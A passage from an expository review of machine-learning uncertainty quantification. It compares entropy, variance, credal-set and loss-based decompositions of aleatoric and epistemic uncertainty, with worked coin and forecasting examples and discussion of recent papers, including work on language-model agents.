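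A2 also assumes that a uniform belief represents ignorance, and many statisticians reject this. A person with a uniform belief about the chance of heads must also hold a fairly definite opinion about the chance of two heads in a row, which is that it has a 50% probability of being below one quarter. Wimmer and colleagues raise a related doubt in their conclusion. The same uniform distribution describes a forecaster that knows nothing and one that knows the coin came from a box in which all biases are equally common. For the forecaster that knows about the box, 0.5 nats is the right estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because that is the average entropy of the coins in the box. The objection to entropy applies only to the forecaster that knows nothing, and the problem could equally be that the uniform distribution doesn't distinguish the two forecasters.

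### Disagreement near certainty

Under A5, epistemic uncertainty should depend on how spread out a belief is and not on where it lies. If two networks put the chance of rain at 0.4 and 0.6, their mutual information is 0.020 nats. If they put it at 0.8 and 1.0, the mutual information is 0.075 nats, nearly four times as much, although the variance between them is 0.01 in both cases.

Sale and colleagues consider A5 important because it stops an estimate of ignorance from picking up the noise that the forecaster believes in. They add that if the estimate changes at all, it should fall as the belief moves towards certainty. Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a uniform belief from 0.3 to 0.7, which they then shift to 0.45 to 0.85. They report mutual information of 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second, but the second figure is too high. Alamri and colleagues give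 0.027 and 0.030 nats, or 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the shift changes mutual information only slightly in the middle of the range. The change becomes large only near 0 and 1.

Alamri and colleagues reply that this is correct behaviour under log loss. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether the true chance of rain is 0.8 or 1.0 and reports 0.9. If the truth is 0.8, its expected log loss is 0.044 nats higher than if it had reported 0.8. If the truth is 1.0, the excess is 0.105. The average excess is 0.075, which is the mutual information. A forecaster that can't tell whether the chance is 0.4 or 0.6 and reports 0.5 has an excess of 0.020 either way. Learning the true chance would reduce the first forecaster's expected loss more, so its epistemic uncertainty is higher.

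The general rule comes from the curvature of the entropy function, which at a probability $u$ is $1/[u(1-u)]$. That is 4 at 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. For a small spread around a mean forecast $\mu$, with $\Theta$ standing for the uncertain probability,

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Theta)}{2\mu(1-\mu)}$$

and it is never less than twice the variance. The same curvature gives rare outcomes extra weight when there are many classes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) works out that each class contributes in proportion to its variance divided by its mean probability, so a given variance counts fifty times as much for a class at 0.01 as for a class at 0.5.

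Sometimes we would want a measure of epistemic uncertainty to depend on the predicted probabilities themselves as well as the gap between them. Suppose two networks read a scan and put the chance of a tumour at 0.1% and 1.9%. A doctor might well order a biopsy only on the higher estimate, which is nineteen times the lower one. The variance between them is 0.000081, the same as for two networks at 49.1% and 50.9%, whose disagreement would hardly matter. Mutual information is about thirty times higher for the first pair, whereas a measure that satisfied A5 would have to give both pairs the same value.

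The pairs involve the same amount of ignorance when it is measured in percentage points, but very different amounts when it is measured in odds, which are often the natural scale for evidence. Alamri and colleagues prove that disagreement is unaffected by shifts, for every belief, if and only if the loss is quadratic, so adopting A5 means requiring squared error. They also show that, with two outcomes, log loss penalises without limit a model that expects something that almost never happens, which no quadratic loss can do. It therefore seems that someone who cares about squared error should adopt the axiom, but someone who cares about rare events should not.

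### The proposed replacements

Several measures compete to replace mutual information. The table applies them to the two coins and to the two pairs of rain forecasts.

| Epistemic measure | Trick coin | Unknown bias | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.8 or 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| Variance between models | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Distance to a certain belief | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
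| Width of the credal set | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Upper minus lower entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |

Variance must be adapted for classification, because labels such as "cat" and "horse" have no mean. Sale and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question, split the variance of each answer into a part within models and a part between models, and sum each part across the labels. Suppose one network gives the labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The variance between the networks is zero for A and 0.01 each for B and C, so it would make sense to collect more examples of B and C. One of the handwritten digits in the paper shows the same pattern, with a settled estimate for the label 4 and unsettled estimates for 2 and 6.

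The sum can also weight the labels by importance. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend this for medicine, where missing one subtype of a disease may cost far more than missing another, and extend the label-by-label treatment to entropy. (Unequal weights do sacrifice A4, because the even forecast is then no longer the most uncertain one.)

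Switching from entropy to variance changed little in practice. The 2023 paper tested how well ensembles of five networks tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, measured by the probability that an unfamiliar image gets higher epistemic uncertainty than a familiar one. Networks trained on pictures of clothing and shown handwritten digits scored 0.882 with variance and 0.895 with mutual information. Networks trained on small photographs and shown house numbers scored 0.761 and 0.760. So the case for variance rests on A4, A5 and the breakdown by label.

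In 2023, Sale, Bengs and colleagues proposed a distance-based measure of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how far a belief is from the nearest belief that is certain of one probability, counting both how much weight has to move and how far. For the trick coin, half the weight has to move by 1, or all of it by 0.5, an average of 0.5 either way. For the coin of unknown bias, the weight has to move by 0.25 on average to gather at 0.5, so the trick coin still has more epistemic uncertainty. Shifting a belief leaves these distances unchanged, so the measure satisfies A5.

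#### Credal sets

Only credal sets change the ranking of the coins. A credal set is an unweighted collection of probabilities that the forecaster considers plausible. Shaker and Hüllermeier explain that the approach grew out of dissatisfaction with the uniform prior as a model of ignorance. It replaces the single prior with a set of priors and updates each one on the data.

For a coin, a common choice is a set of priors that each count as two imaginary tosses, with every possible division between heads and tails. After $n$ real tosses with $k$ heads, the predicted probability of heads ranges from $k/(n+2)$ to $(k+2)/(n+2)$. This range is 0 to 1 before any tosses, 0.417 to 0.583 after ten tosses with five heads, and only 0.02 wide after 98 tosses. For a coin known to be fair, the range has zero width from the start. The representation therefore distinguishes ignorance about the coin from knowledge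 that the odds are even.

There are two common ways to turn the set into a number. The generalised Hartley measure extends an old rule that takes the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With two outcomes, it equals the width of the interval times $\ln 2$, so it satisfies A5. The other method subtracts the lowest entropy of any probability in the set from the highest. This breaks A5 far more severely than mutual information does. The difference is 0.020 nats for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 but 0.500 nats for the equally wide interval from 0.8 to 1.0.

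A credal set doesn't show which of the probabilities in it are more plausible. Credal sets usually have to be convex, meaning that they include everything between their members, so the set for the trick coin contains 0.5, a bias its forecaster has ruled out. One outlying network can also widen the set for a whole ensemble. The three networks that predicted rain with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have an interval of width 0.6, and ten more networks at 0.6 would not narrow it, although they would cut the variance from 0.06 to about 0.014. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build their intervals this way, from the lowest member to the highest, and describe a rival method that discards outlying members to keep the set from growing too large. A new way of summarising an ensemble also can't supply information that its members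 lack. Wang, Faza and colleagues object that most credal ensembles capture little more than the effect of random starting weights, so they train their own members with different degrees of emphasis on the hardest examples, to imitate possible changes between training and use.

#### Measures matched to the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, let the user pick a scoring rule instead of searching for a single best measure. They define the epistemic part as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities. Log loss gives mutual information, as before. The Brier score, which is squared error summed over the labels, gives the label-wise variance. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong guesses, gives a new measure.

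Under zero-one loss, disagreement matters only if it would change the guess. The rain ensemble has an average forecast of 0.6, so it guesses rain. Two of the networks would guess the same. The third, at 0.3, would guess dry and expect to be right 70% of the time instead of 30%, a saving of 0.4. Averaged over three networks, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.133. Networks at 0.8 and 1.0 would both guess rain, so theirs is zero, which reverses the order that mutual information gives to the two pairs in the table. (A zero here doesn't mean that the forecaster knows the probability. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, so it can't detect every error in a forecast.)

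Hofman and colleagues compared the measures on three tasks. When a model could decline to answer some questions, total uncertainty worked best if it was computed with the same loss used to score the remaining answers. For choosing which examples to have labelled, the zero-one measure consistently did best. Mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This last result counts against abandoning mutual information, because unfamiliar inputs are the standard test case for epistemic uncertainty. It also suggests that the axioms are a poor guide to which measure will work.

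### Must the two parts sum to the total?

The entropy and variance decompositions both treat total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and Wimmer and colleagues question whether they should. They argue that before the first toss of the coin of unknown bias, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves nothing for aleatoric uncertainty. But the coin may be fair, in which case its aleatoric uncertainty is as high as it can be.

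They infer that total uncertainty minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise, and that this bound rises towards the true value as data come in. Expected entropy, however, averages over the forecaster's current beliefs, so it can lie above or below the true value, and the forecaster can't tell which. Before the first toss it is 0.5 nats, although the forecaster knows only that the noise is between 0 and 0.693 nats.

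One option is to keep total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts but treat the aleatoric part as a lower bound. Credal sets allow this, with the highest entropy in the set as the total and the lowest as the aleatoric part. For an untossed coin, the lower bound is zero and all 0.693 nats are epistemic. After ten tosses with five heads, the bound is 0.679 nats and only 0.014 are epistemic. Wimmer and colleagues also consider letting the parts add up to more than the total, or measuring them on different scales. In 2022, Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker proposed a version of the different-scales approach for credal sets, in which epistemic uncertainty can reach twice the aleatoric maximum.

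The other reply is that for expected losses, the sum doesn't have to be assumed. A forecaster that says 50% has an expected log loss of 0.693 on any coin. That loss is entirely aleatoric if the coin is fair, entirely epistemic if it has two heads, and 0.500 aleatoric plus 0.193 epistemic if its true bias is 0.8. The parts add up in every case, and the aleatoric part is the coin's true aleatoric uncertainty. Averaging over all biases with equal weight gives the familiar split of 0.5 aleatoric and 0.193 epistemic.

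Anyone who gives this reply must concede, though, that the decomposition measures the loss caused by ignorance, and that this loss can be zero by luck. In the fair coin example, the forecaster knew nothing about the coin, said 50%, and lost nothing by its ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues want a measure of ignorance itself, which should start high whatever the coin's bias. There is no guarantee that such a measure can be added to an amount of noise. The loss is usually the more useful number when the estimate will inform a decision.

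### The 2023 experiments

Wimmer and colleagues supported their theory with tests on images. They compared ensembles of ten networks with a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws ten variants from a bell curve around its weights. All uncertainties were on a scale from 0 to 1. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) shows how using ten networks itself restricts the values mutual information can take.

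When the researchers increased the training data from 1% of a collection of small colour photographs to all of it, the ensemble's expected entropy fell from 0.71 to 0.05, although the photographs were no less noisy. On handwritten digits, with 1% of the data, the Laplace approximation gave estimates of 0.77 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.01 for aleatoric, while the ensemble gave 0.02 and 0.03. When the researchers shrank the digits to three pixels by three, they expected both of the ensemble's estimates to rise somewhat, but the aleatoric estimate rose to 0.53 while the epistemic estimate stayed near 0.01.

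These results are evidence against trusting the estimates, but less clearly against entropy as a measure. The Laplace approximation and the ensemble used identical formulas, so their disagreement about the digits comes from how they approximate the posterior. A low epistemic estimate for the shrunken digits may even be right, since tens of thousands of examples are plenty for learning what can be inferred from nine pixels. The fall in expected entropy on the photographs is surprising only if we expect the aleatoric estimate to approach its final value from below. For a Bayesian with a uniform belief about a coin's bias, that estimate starts at 0.5 nats and correctly falls towards zero if the coin keeps landing heads.

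## The view that two categories are too few

The fall in expected entropy on Wimmer and colleagues' photographs may or may not count as a failure, depending on what "aleatoric" means. If it means the uncertainty that remains after plenty of data, the estimate from 1% of the photographs was very poor, but every estimate was right by definition if it means the expected entropy at the time. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues cite the 2023 experiments as evidence that such estimates can be far off. They argue that much of the confusion arises because researchers want to discuss more than two quantities but have only two words for them.

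### Seven quantities under two labels

Bickford Smith and colleagues count four quantities that researchers call aleatoric and three that they call epistemic. They find most of the competing meanings in Kendall and Gal's influential 2017 paper on computer vision and in Gal's reading of the entropy decomposition.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a uniform belief about a coin's bias and sees one toss, which lands heads. The table gives all seven quantities in nats, first if the coin is fair and then if it has two heads.

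| Label | Quantity | Fair coin | Two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process behind the training data, per toss | 0.693 | 0 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process behind the test data, per toss | 0.693 | 0 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the prediction after unlimited data | 0.693 | 0 |
| Aleatoric | Expected entropy under current beliefs | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the parameters | −0.193 | −0.193 |
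| Epistemic | Mutual information between the next toss and the parameters | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Epistemic | Fall in predictive entropy after unlimited data | −0.057 | 0.637 |

(The parameter entropy is negative because the bias is a continuous quantity, for which entropy has no floor at zero.)

The forecaster can calculate only the three quantities that are the same for both coins. The other four depend on which coin it is. If the coin is fair, more tosses will make the forecaster slightly less certain about the next one, since its current prediction of 2/3 is too confident.

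The first three rows agree here only because the forecaster is tested on the same coin and has a suitable model of it. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of easy training images at random, and a careful panel labels the test images. The training labels have an entropy of 0.325 nats per image, and the test labels have none. Or suppose a machine prints heads and tails in strict alternation, and the forecaster's model assumes a coin with a fixed bias. The sequence has no entropy once we know the first result, but the forecaster's prediction settles at 50%, with an entropy of 0.693 nats.

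Parameter entropy can also differ greatly from uncertainty about predictions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A forecaster who is unsure only about the ordering has a parameter entropy of 15.1 nats and no uncertainty about any prediction.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that this does practical harm, because researchers design and evaluate methods on the assumption that these quantities match. For example, they call it misleading to suggest, as Kendall and Gal did, that aleatoric uncertainty stays level on inputs far from the training data. Expected entropy, the quantity people actually compute, is not guaranteed to stay level on those inputs.

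### Uncertainty as expected loss

Their replacement starts from a decision. Somebody has to choose an action $a$ without knowing some fact $z$, and $\ell(a, z)$ is the loss that follows. After $n$ observations, the person's beliefs about $z$ are $p_n(z)$. The best action under those beliefs is the one with the lowest expected loss, and the uncertainty is the loss the person still expects after choosing it:

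$$h[p_n(z)] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}[\ell(a, z)]$$

This definition goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1962. The familiar measures follow from it once we choose a loss. Suppose the action is a single guess at a number and the loss is the squared error. If $\mu$ is the mean of $p_n(z)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(a - z)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(z) + (a - \mu)^2$$

The second term vanishes when the guess is $\mu$, which leaves the variance. Now suppose the action is to report a whole distribution $a(z)$ and the loss is log loss. Then

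$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln a(z)] = H(p_n) + \mathrm{KL}(p_n \,\|\, a)$$

The divergence vanishes when the report equals the belief, which leaves the entropy.

Other decisions lead to less familiar measures. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a patient antibiotics. An unnecessary course causes 1 unit of harm and an untreated infection causes 9. If the probability of infection is $p$, treating has an expected loss of $1 - p$ and withholding treatment has an expected loss of $9p$, so the doctor's uncertainty is the smaller of the two. It peaks at 0.9 when $p$ is 10%, where both options have the same expected loss. At 50% it is 0.5, because treating is clearly better. Entropy gives the opposite order, with 0.325 nats at 10% and 0.693 at 50%.

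For Bickford Smith and colleagues, the choice between entropy and variance is therefore not a matter of taste or axioms.

### Reduction under a stated plan

An observation may raise or lower uncertainty, depending on what it turns out to be. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore average over the data that a plan for gathering it, $\pi$, would really produce. For $m$ further observations, the *expected uncertainty reduction* is

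$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi, m) = h[p_n(z)] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{n+m}(z)]\big]$$

Say the doctor's patient has a 10% chance of infection, and a swab test is right 90% of the time whether or not the patient is infected. The test comes back positive 18% of the time, which raises the probability of infection to 50% and leaves an uncertainty of 0.5. Otherwise it comes back negative, which lowers the probability to about 1.2% and leaves an uncertainty of 0.11. The average uncertainty after the test is 0.18, so the test reduces the doctor's uncertainty by 0.72.

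The uncertainty that unlimited testing can remove depends on how the tests are done. If a nurse takes a fresh swab each time and the errors are independent, the uncertainty falls to zero, so all 0.9 is reducible. If the laboratory keeps retesting one swab and the error lies in the swab, every result matches the first, so 0.18 is irreducible.

How much uncertainty the first test removes also depends on the loss. The test reduces the doctor's expected loss by 80%, but under log loss it reduces the expected entropy by 45%, from 0.325 to 0.179 nats. A positive result raises the entropy to 0.693 nats.

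The third ingredient is the learning method. If a forecaster assumes that the alternating machine has a fixed bias, the entropy of the predictions settles at 0.693 nats. For a forecaster who also looks at the previous result, it soon approaches zero. Bickford Smith and colleagues allow any method that turns data into predictions, including a single neural network, and treat the random seed as part of the data. Unlike the entropy decomposition, their definition doesn't need a distribution over parameters.

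As $m$ goes to infinity, the current uncertainty splits into a reducible part and an irreducible part. Under three strict conditions, the split does not depend on the plan for choosing inputs: the model class contains the truth, the updating is exactly Bayesian, and the plan covers the inputs densely. Because nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues advise practitioners to pay less attention to this split and to estimate how much a realistic amount of data would reduce uncertainty. This estimate still requires simulating the future data with a model and usually approximating the update. Errors in both are likely to grow as the simulation extends further ahead.

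### Mutual information as an estimate

People who use mutual information to choose training data call it the BALD score, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that it estimates the long-run fall in predictive entropy, provided that unlimited data would lead the forecaster to a single parameter setting. It is the best estimate under squared error, but only under the forecaster's own beliefs.

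Those beliefs can be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a uniform belief about a coin's bias, and the coin, which is fair, lands heads eight times in a row. The forecaster now gives heads a 90% chance, with an entropy of 0.325 nats and a mutual information of 0.042 nats. It therefore expects its entropy to fall by 0.042 nats in the long run, but with enough tosses the entropy will rise by 0.368 nats.

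It is puzzling, then, that mutual information is so useful for choosing data. In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, total entropy estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty better than mutual information did, yet models made better predictions when their training data was chosen by mutual information.

Their explanation is that mutual information also estimates a shorter-term quantity, which is how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters. For the forecaster in the table, who has seen one head, mutual information is 0.137 nats. If the coin is fair, the next toss will actually reveal 0.085 nats on average, so the estimate is off by 0.051. As an estimate of the long-run fall, it is off by 0.193. If the coin has two heads, the next-toss error is 0.102 and the long-run error is 0.5.

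Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a fair coin and of a bell curve with unknown mean and spread, using 1 to 1,000 observations. They don't claim that the pattern holds everywhere, but it would explain the score's success, because people who choose data usually look only one or a few steps ahead. A score for choosing data also needs only to rank the candidates correctly. Mutual information ranks a toss of the trick coin above a toss of a coin known to be fair, while total entropy ranks them equally.

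Scoring data by how much it reveals about a model's weights can still favour the wrong data when the goal is to predict well on particular cases. A scan of a child may reveal the most about the model's weights but be of little help to a clinic that treats only adults. In 2023, Bickford Smith and colleagues instead proposed scoring data by the information it gives about the target predictions.

### Conflicting definitions and conversations

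Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. Their main example is a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain of heads and one certain of tails, which is the same belief as in the trick coin example. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain plausible, because the learner has ruled out all but two. Other researchers define it by how much training data lies near the input, which the example doesn't specify.

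They mistakenly attribute the second definition to Wimmer and colleagues' axioms. Axiom A3 requires the split belief to have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the uniform one, so the axioms don't allow the split belief's to be nearly zero. The conflict remains for anyone who measures epistemic uncertainty by counting possibilities. For example, the share of possible biases that the learner hasn't ruled out is 1 for the uniform belief and 0 for the split one.

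Their other argument is that a chatbot's uncertainty can look aleatoric or epistemic depending on whether it may ask the user a question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's usual answer is that a new feature changes the modelling setup. Kirchhof and colleagues reply that a chatbot's inputs were always strings of text, so a longer conversation is another point in the same space. This weakens the usual answer but doesn't refute it, since a defender can still require the analyst to state whether the chatbot may ask questions. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' terms, asking a question is one plan for gathering data.

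Kirchhof and colleagues would rather study the problems that a language-model agent has to handle. The first is *underspecification*, where the user hasn't made the task or its context clear. For example, the answer to when the first Harry Potter film came out may depend on the country. One analysis they cite found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. They also want agents to learn which follow-up questions are worth asking, because users lose patience. Finally, they suggest that an agent could explain in words which answers it is considering and what information would decide between them, though they accept that a number is better when another program will read the output.

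Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, add a third term for underspecification. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow in Paris, and the chatbot assigns equal probability to Paris, France, and Paris, Texas. The chance of rain is 90% in one and 10% in the other, so the chatbot's forecast is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Once the user specifies which Paris, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.368 is *specification uncertainty*, the expected benefit of asking which Paris the user means. The remaining 0.325 is *residual aleatoric uncertainty*, and a separate epistemic term covers any doubt about the forecasts.

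Hou and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed measuring the effect of clarifications, would have called the 0.325 nats epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that this uncertainty remains even if the chatbot's two probabilities of rain are exactly right, so the label would lead an engineer to try to improve forecasts that are already perfect. Under their three-way split, the chatbot should ask for clarification when specification uncertainty is high and abstain when residual uncertainty is high, while high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to improve the model.

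Their experiments support the new term for one of these purposes. They had a language model write five possible clarifications for each question and measured how often an ambiguous question scored higher than a clear one, where guessing gives 0.5. On 1,971 open-domain questions, specification uncertainty scored between 0.60 and 0.67 for three ensembles, and every other measure scored between 0.44 and 0.55. When the researchers instead deleted the key passage from a text, specification uncertainty scored 0.77 to 0.79, but ordinary total entropy came close without any clarifications, at 0.73 to 0.78. For detecting wrong answers to clear questions, ordinary expected entropy beat the residual term in all six comparisons.

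Others would add different categories. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* proposes *domain uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about whether an input is the kind a model was built for. A tumour classifier given a photograph of a shoe will still output some probability of a tumour, but a model of normal inputs could flag the photograph. The earlier blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues cites Baan and colleagues' list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, none of which fits neatly into either traditional category.

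### Grounding, disagreement and average entropy

A forecaster can be certain and wrong, and none of the uncertainty measures discussed so far would show the error. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore separate a model's uncertainty from its performance and from the spread of the data. For example, a forecaster that gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads has an uncertainty of 0.325 nats, but its average log loss is 1.204 nats and the coin's entropy is 0.693 nats. Finding the gap between the forecaster's uncertainty and its loss requires comparing its forecasts with real outcomes.

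Alamri and colleagues build that comparison into a single formula. They take outcomes that the model considers likely and score them by their true probabilities. Under log loss, a model $q_\theta$ facing a true distribution $p$ has an expected score of $-\sum_y q_\theta(y) \ln p(y)$. This expression is linear in $q_\theta$, so averaging it over an ensemble simply replaces $q_\theta$ with the average prediction $\bar q$:

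$$-\sum_y \bar q(y) \ln p(y) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + H(\bar q)$$

The entropy of the average prediction splits into mutual information and expected entropy as before, which gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)}_{\text{grounding}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, \bar q)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}}$$

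The three networks that predict rain with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a disagreement of 0.137 nats and an average entropy of 0.536. If the true chance of rain is 0.6, the grounding term is zero. If the true chance is 0.3, it is 0.192, and the other two terms don't change.

Even the role of disagreement depends on how people use the ensemble. If they use the average forecast, the 0.137 nats of disagreement are part of its uncertainty, but if they pick one network at random, the 0.137 nats are part of that network's expected distance from the truth.

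Calculating the grounding term requires the true probabilities, which are usually unknown for real data. The term is also asymmetric. If a model gives a 10% chance to something impossible, its grounding term is infinite, which Alamri and colleagues consider suitable for detecting a kind of hallucination. But if a model rules out an accident with a true probability of 10%, its grounding term is only 0.105 nats. The divergence in the other direction is infinite in that case, so it would better suit someone worried about overlooked dangers.

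Alamri and colleagues decline to call disagreement epistemic, because its formula does not involve learning. They think "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are still usable if people name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. More computing time can bring a model closer to the best fit for its data, more data can bring that fit closer to the best model in the class, and a richer class can bring the best model closer to the truth. They show that expected uncertainty reduction, with unlimited data and averaged over inputs, equals the change in uncertainty from moving from the best fit to the best model in the class. Bickford Smith and colleagues' scheme therefore covers data but not computing time or the richness of the model class.

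### Choosing a measure without a clear loss

All of this assumes that the practitioner knows the loss. A hospital may be able to quantify the harm of a missed infection, but the developer of a general chatbot can't list the decisions its users will make, let alone quantify the harm each mistake would do them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and mention two options from the statistician Christian Robert. An *intrinsic loss* compares the distributions that two parameter settings imply instead of the settings themselves, and a *random loss* treats the loss as uncertain too. Both still require judgement about how to compare distributions or which losses to consider.

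A result of Alamri and colleagues is more helpful in practice, since it limits how much the choice can matter. For a yes-or-no outcome, if every predicted probability lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$, then

$$2\,\mathrm{Var} \le \text{mutual information} \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

When all the predictions are between 10% and 90%, mutual information is therefore between 2 and 5.6 times the variance. If one input has more than 2.8 times the variance of another, both measures rank it higher, so the practitioner doesn't need to choose between log loss and squared error. If predictions can be as extreme as 0.1%, the factor of 2.8 grows to about 250, and the choice can matter much more.

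The bound doesn't help with decisions that have a sharp threshold. If two models give infection probabilities of 40% and 60%, the doctor treats either way and gains nothing by learning which is right. If they give 5% and 15%, learning which is right would cut the expected loss by 0.25, even though the variance between the models is only a quarter as large.

For some tasks, even a practitioner with a clear goal can't derive a measure this way. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that a model allowed to abstain does best if it answers the cases with the lowest expected loss first, so its uncertainty measure should match the loss on its answers. But they point out that when success at a task depends on how a measure ranks a whole collection of inputs, individual cases have no loss of their own. To choose a measure for detecting unfamiliar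 inputs, they rely on experiments, which favoured mutual information. Someone who has no loss in mind could reasonably start with entropy and check how well it works on the task.

### Whether the two-way split returns

Bickford Smith and colleagues end up dividing total uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, which looks like the epistemic-aleatoric distinction under new names. Sale and colleagues can fairly say that a loss, a learning method and a plan for gathering data are the kind of setup they want people to state.

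The two splits can still disagree. For the forecaster who assumes that the alternating machine has a fixed bias, Bickford Smith and colleagues count all 0.693 nats as irreducible, because no amount of data will help that forecaster. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count all 0.693 nats as epistemic if the previous result is among the inputs, because the true process has no noise. Unlike the traditional epistemic part, the reducible part can also be negative, as with the eight heads in a row.

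A two-way split seems unavoidable whenever somebody asks how much uncertainty a particular change would remove, since one part is the uncertainty the change would remove and the other is what would remain. The critics' stronger point is that different changes produce different splits, and that no single pair of numbers can represent them all. Vashurin and colleagues accept this but keep the word "aleatoric", which they define relative to the information available. Two of them, Kotelevskii and Panov, also co-wrote Sale and colleagues' defence of the dichotomy.

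Kirchhof and colleagues would also keep the terms. They grant that the terms quickly convey a method's rough purpose and remain useful in training, particularly for choosing data, but they ask authors to define them each time. A chatbot that can ask, abstain or request a better model needs at least three numbers for the question about rain in Paris. A forecaster deciding whether to pay for a look at the trick coin needs only one number, which is how much the look would reduce its expected loss.

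## Whether epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes

Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that more data removes. The trick coin easily fits this definition, because a single toss removes all of the epistemic uncertainty. The definition has a problem when the forecaster can collect plenty of data but none about the trick coin. Young builds a counterexample on this idea.

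### Data about one coin, a question about another

The example has two regions of inputs and a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the training region, every label is a fair coin flip, independent of the hidden bit. In the other region, the label equals the hidden bit. All the training data come from the training region, and the question is about the other one.

A forecaster can toss a fair coin as often as it likes, but must predict how a trick coin locked in a drawer will land. Any sequence of results from the fair coin is equally probable whichever trick coin is in the drawer, so Bayes' rule leaves the forecaster's belief at 50/50 after ten tosses or ten million. The mutual information stays at $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and the expected entropy stays at zero. A single toss of the trick coin would reduce the mutual information to zero.

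Suppose that all uncertainty is either aleatoric or epistemic. If mutual information measures the epistemic part, all 0.693 nats are epistemic and the aleatoric part is zero. If the epistemic part is whatever more training data would remove, all 0.693 nats are aleatoric, because more tosses of the fair coin remove nothing. The aleatoric part can't be both zero and 0.693 nats, so the measure and the definition contradict each other.

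Anyone who keeps the two categories must therefore either classify some uncertainty that one toss would eliminate as aleatoric, or classify some uncertainty that no amount of training data reduces as epistemic.

The argument still holds if the coin in the drawer is noisy and lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. The mutual information stays at 0.368 nats and the expected entropy at 0.325, however often the forecaster tosses the fair coin. Tossing the coin in the drawer once lowers the mutual information to 0.146 nats on average, and a second toss lowers it to 0.083.

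The contradiction is exact only if the training data include no tosses of the trick coin. If one training toss in a thousand, chosen at random, uses it, the mutual information after $n$ tosses is on average $0.693 \times 0.999^n$, which is 0.627 nats after 100 tosses, 0.255 after 1,000 and 0.005 after 5,000. More training data then does remove the uncertainty, as the definition requires. But if only one toss in a million uses the trick coin, a thousand tosses remove about a thousandth of the uncertainty, so in practice an input that is very rare in the training data behaves like one that never occurs.

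Hüllermeier and Waegeman have a defence, because they assume that the new case comes from the same distribution as the training data. If that distribution never produces the trick coin, a question about the coin lies outside their setup. They also warn that uncertainty is difficult even to assess when the training and test data differ strongly. The assumption keeps their definitions consistent, but people often want an epistemic estimate precisely because they suspect that a new input is unlike the training data.

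### Three parts instead of two

Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying how the new data will be collected. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the same demand through its data-gathering plan, and the locked drawer breaks its condition that the plan must cover the inputs densely. Young divides total uncertainty into three parts:

- *Aleatoric* uncertainty would remain even if the forecaster knew the hidden variable.
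- *Sample-reducible epistemic* uncertainty would disappear with unlimited further data from the training distribution.
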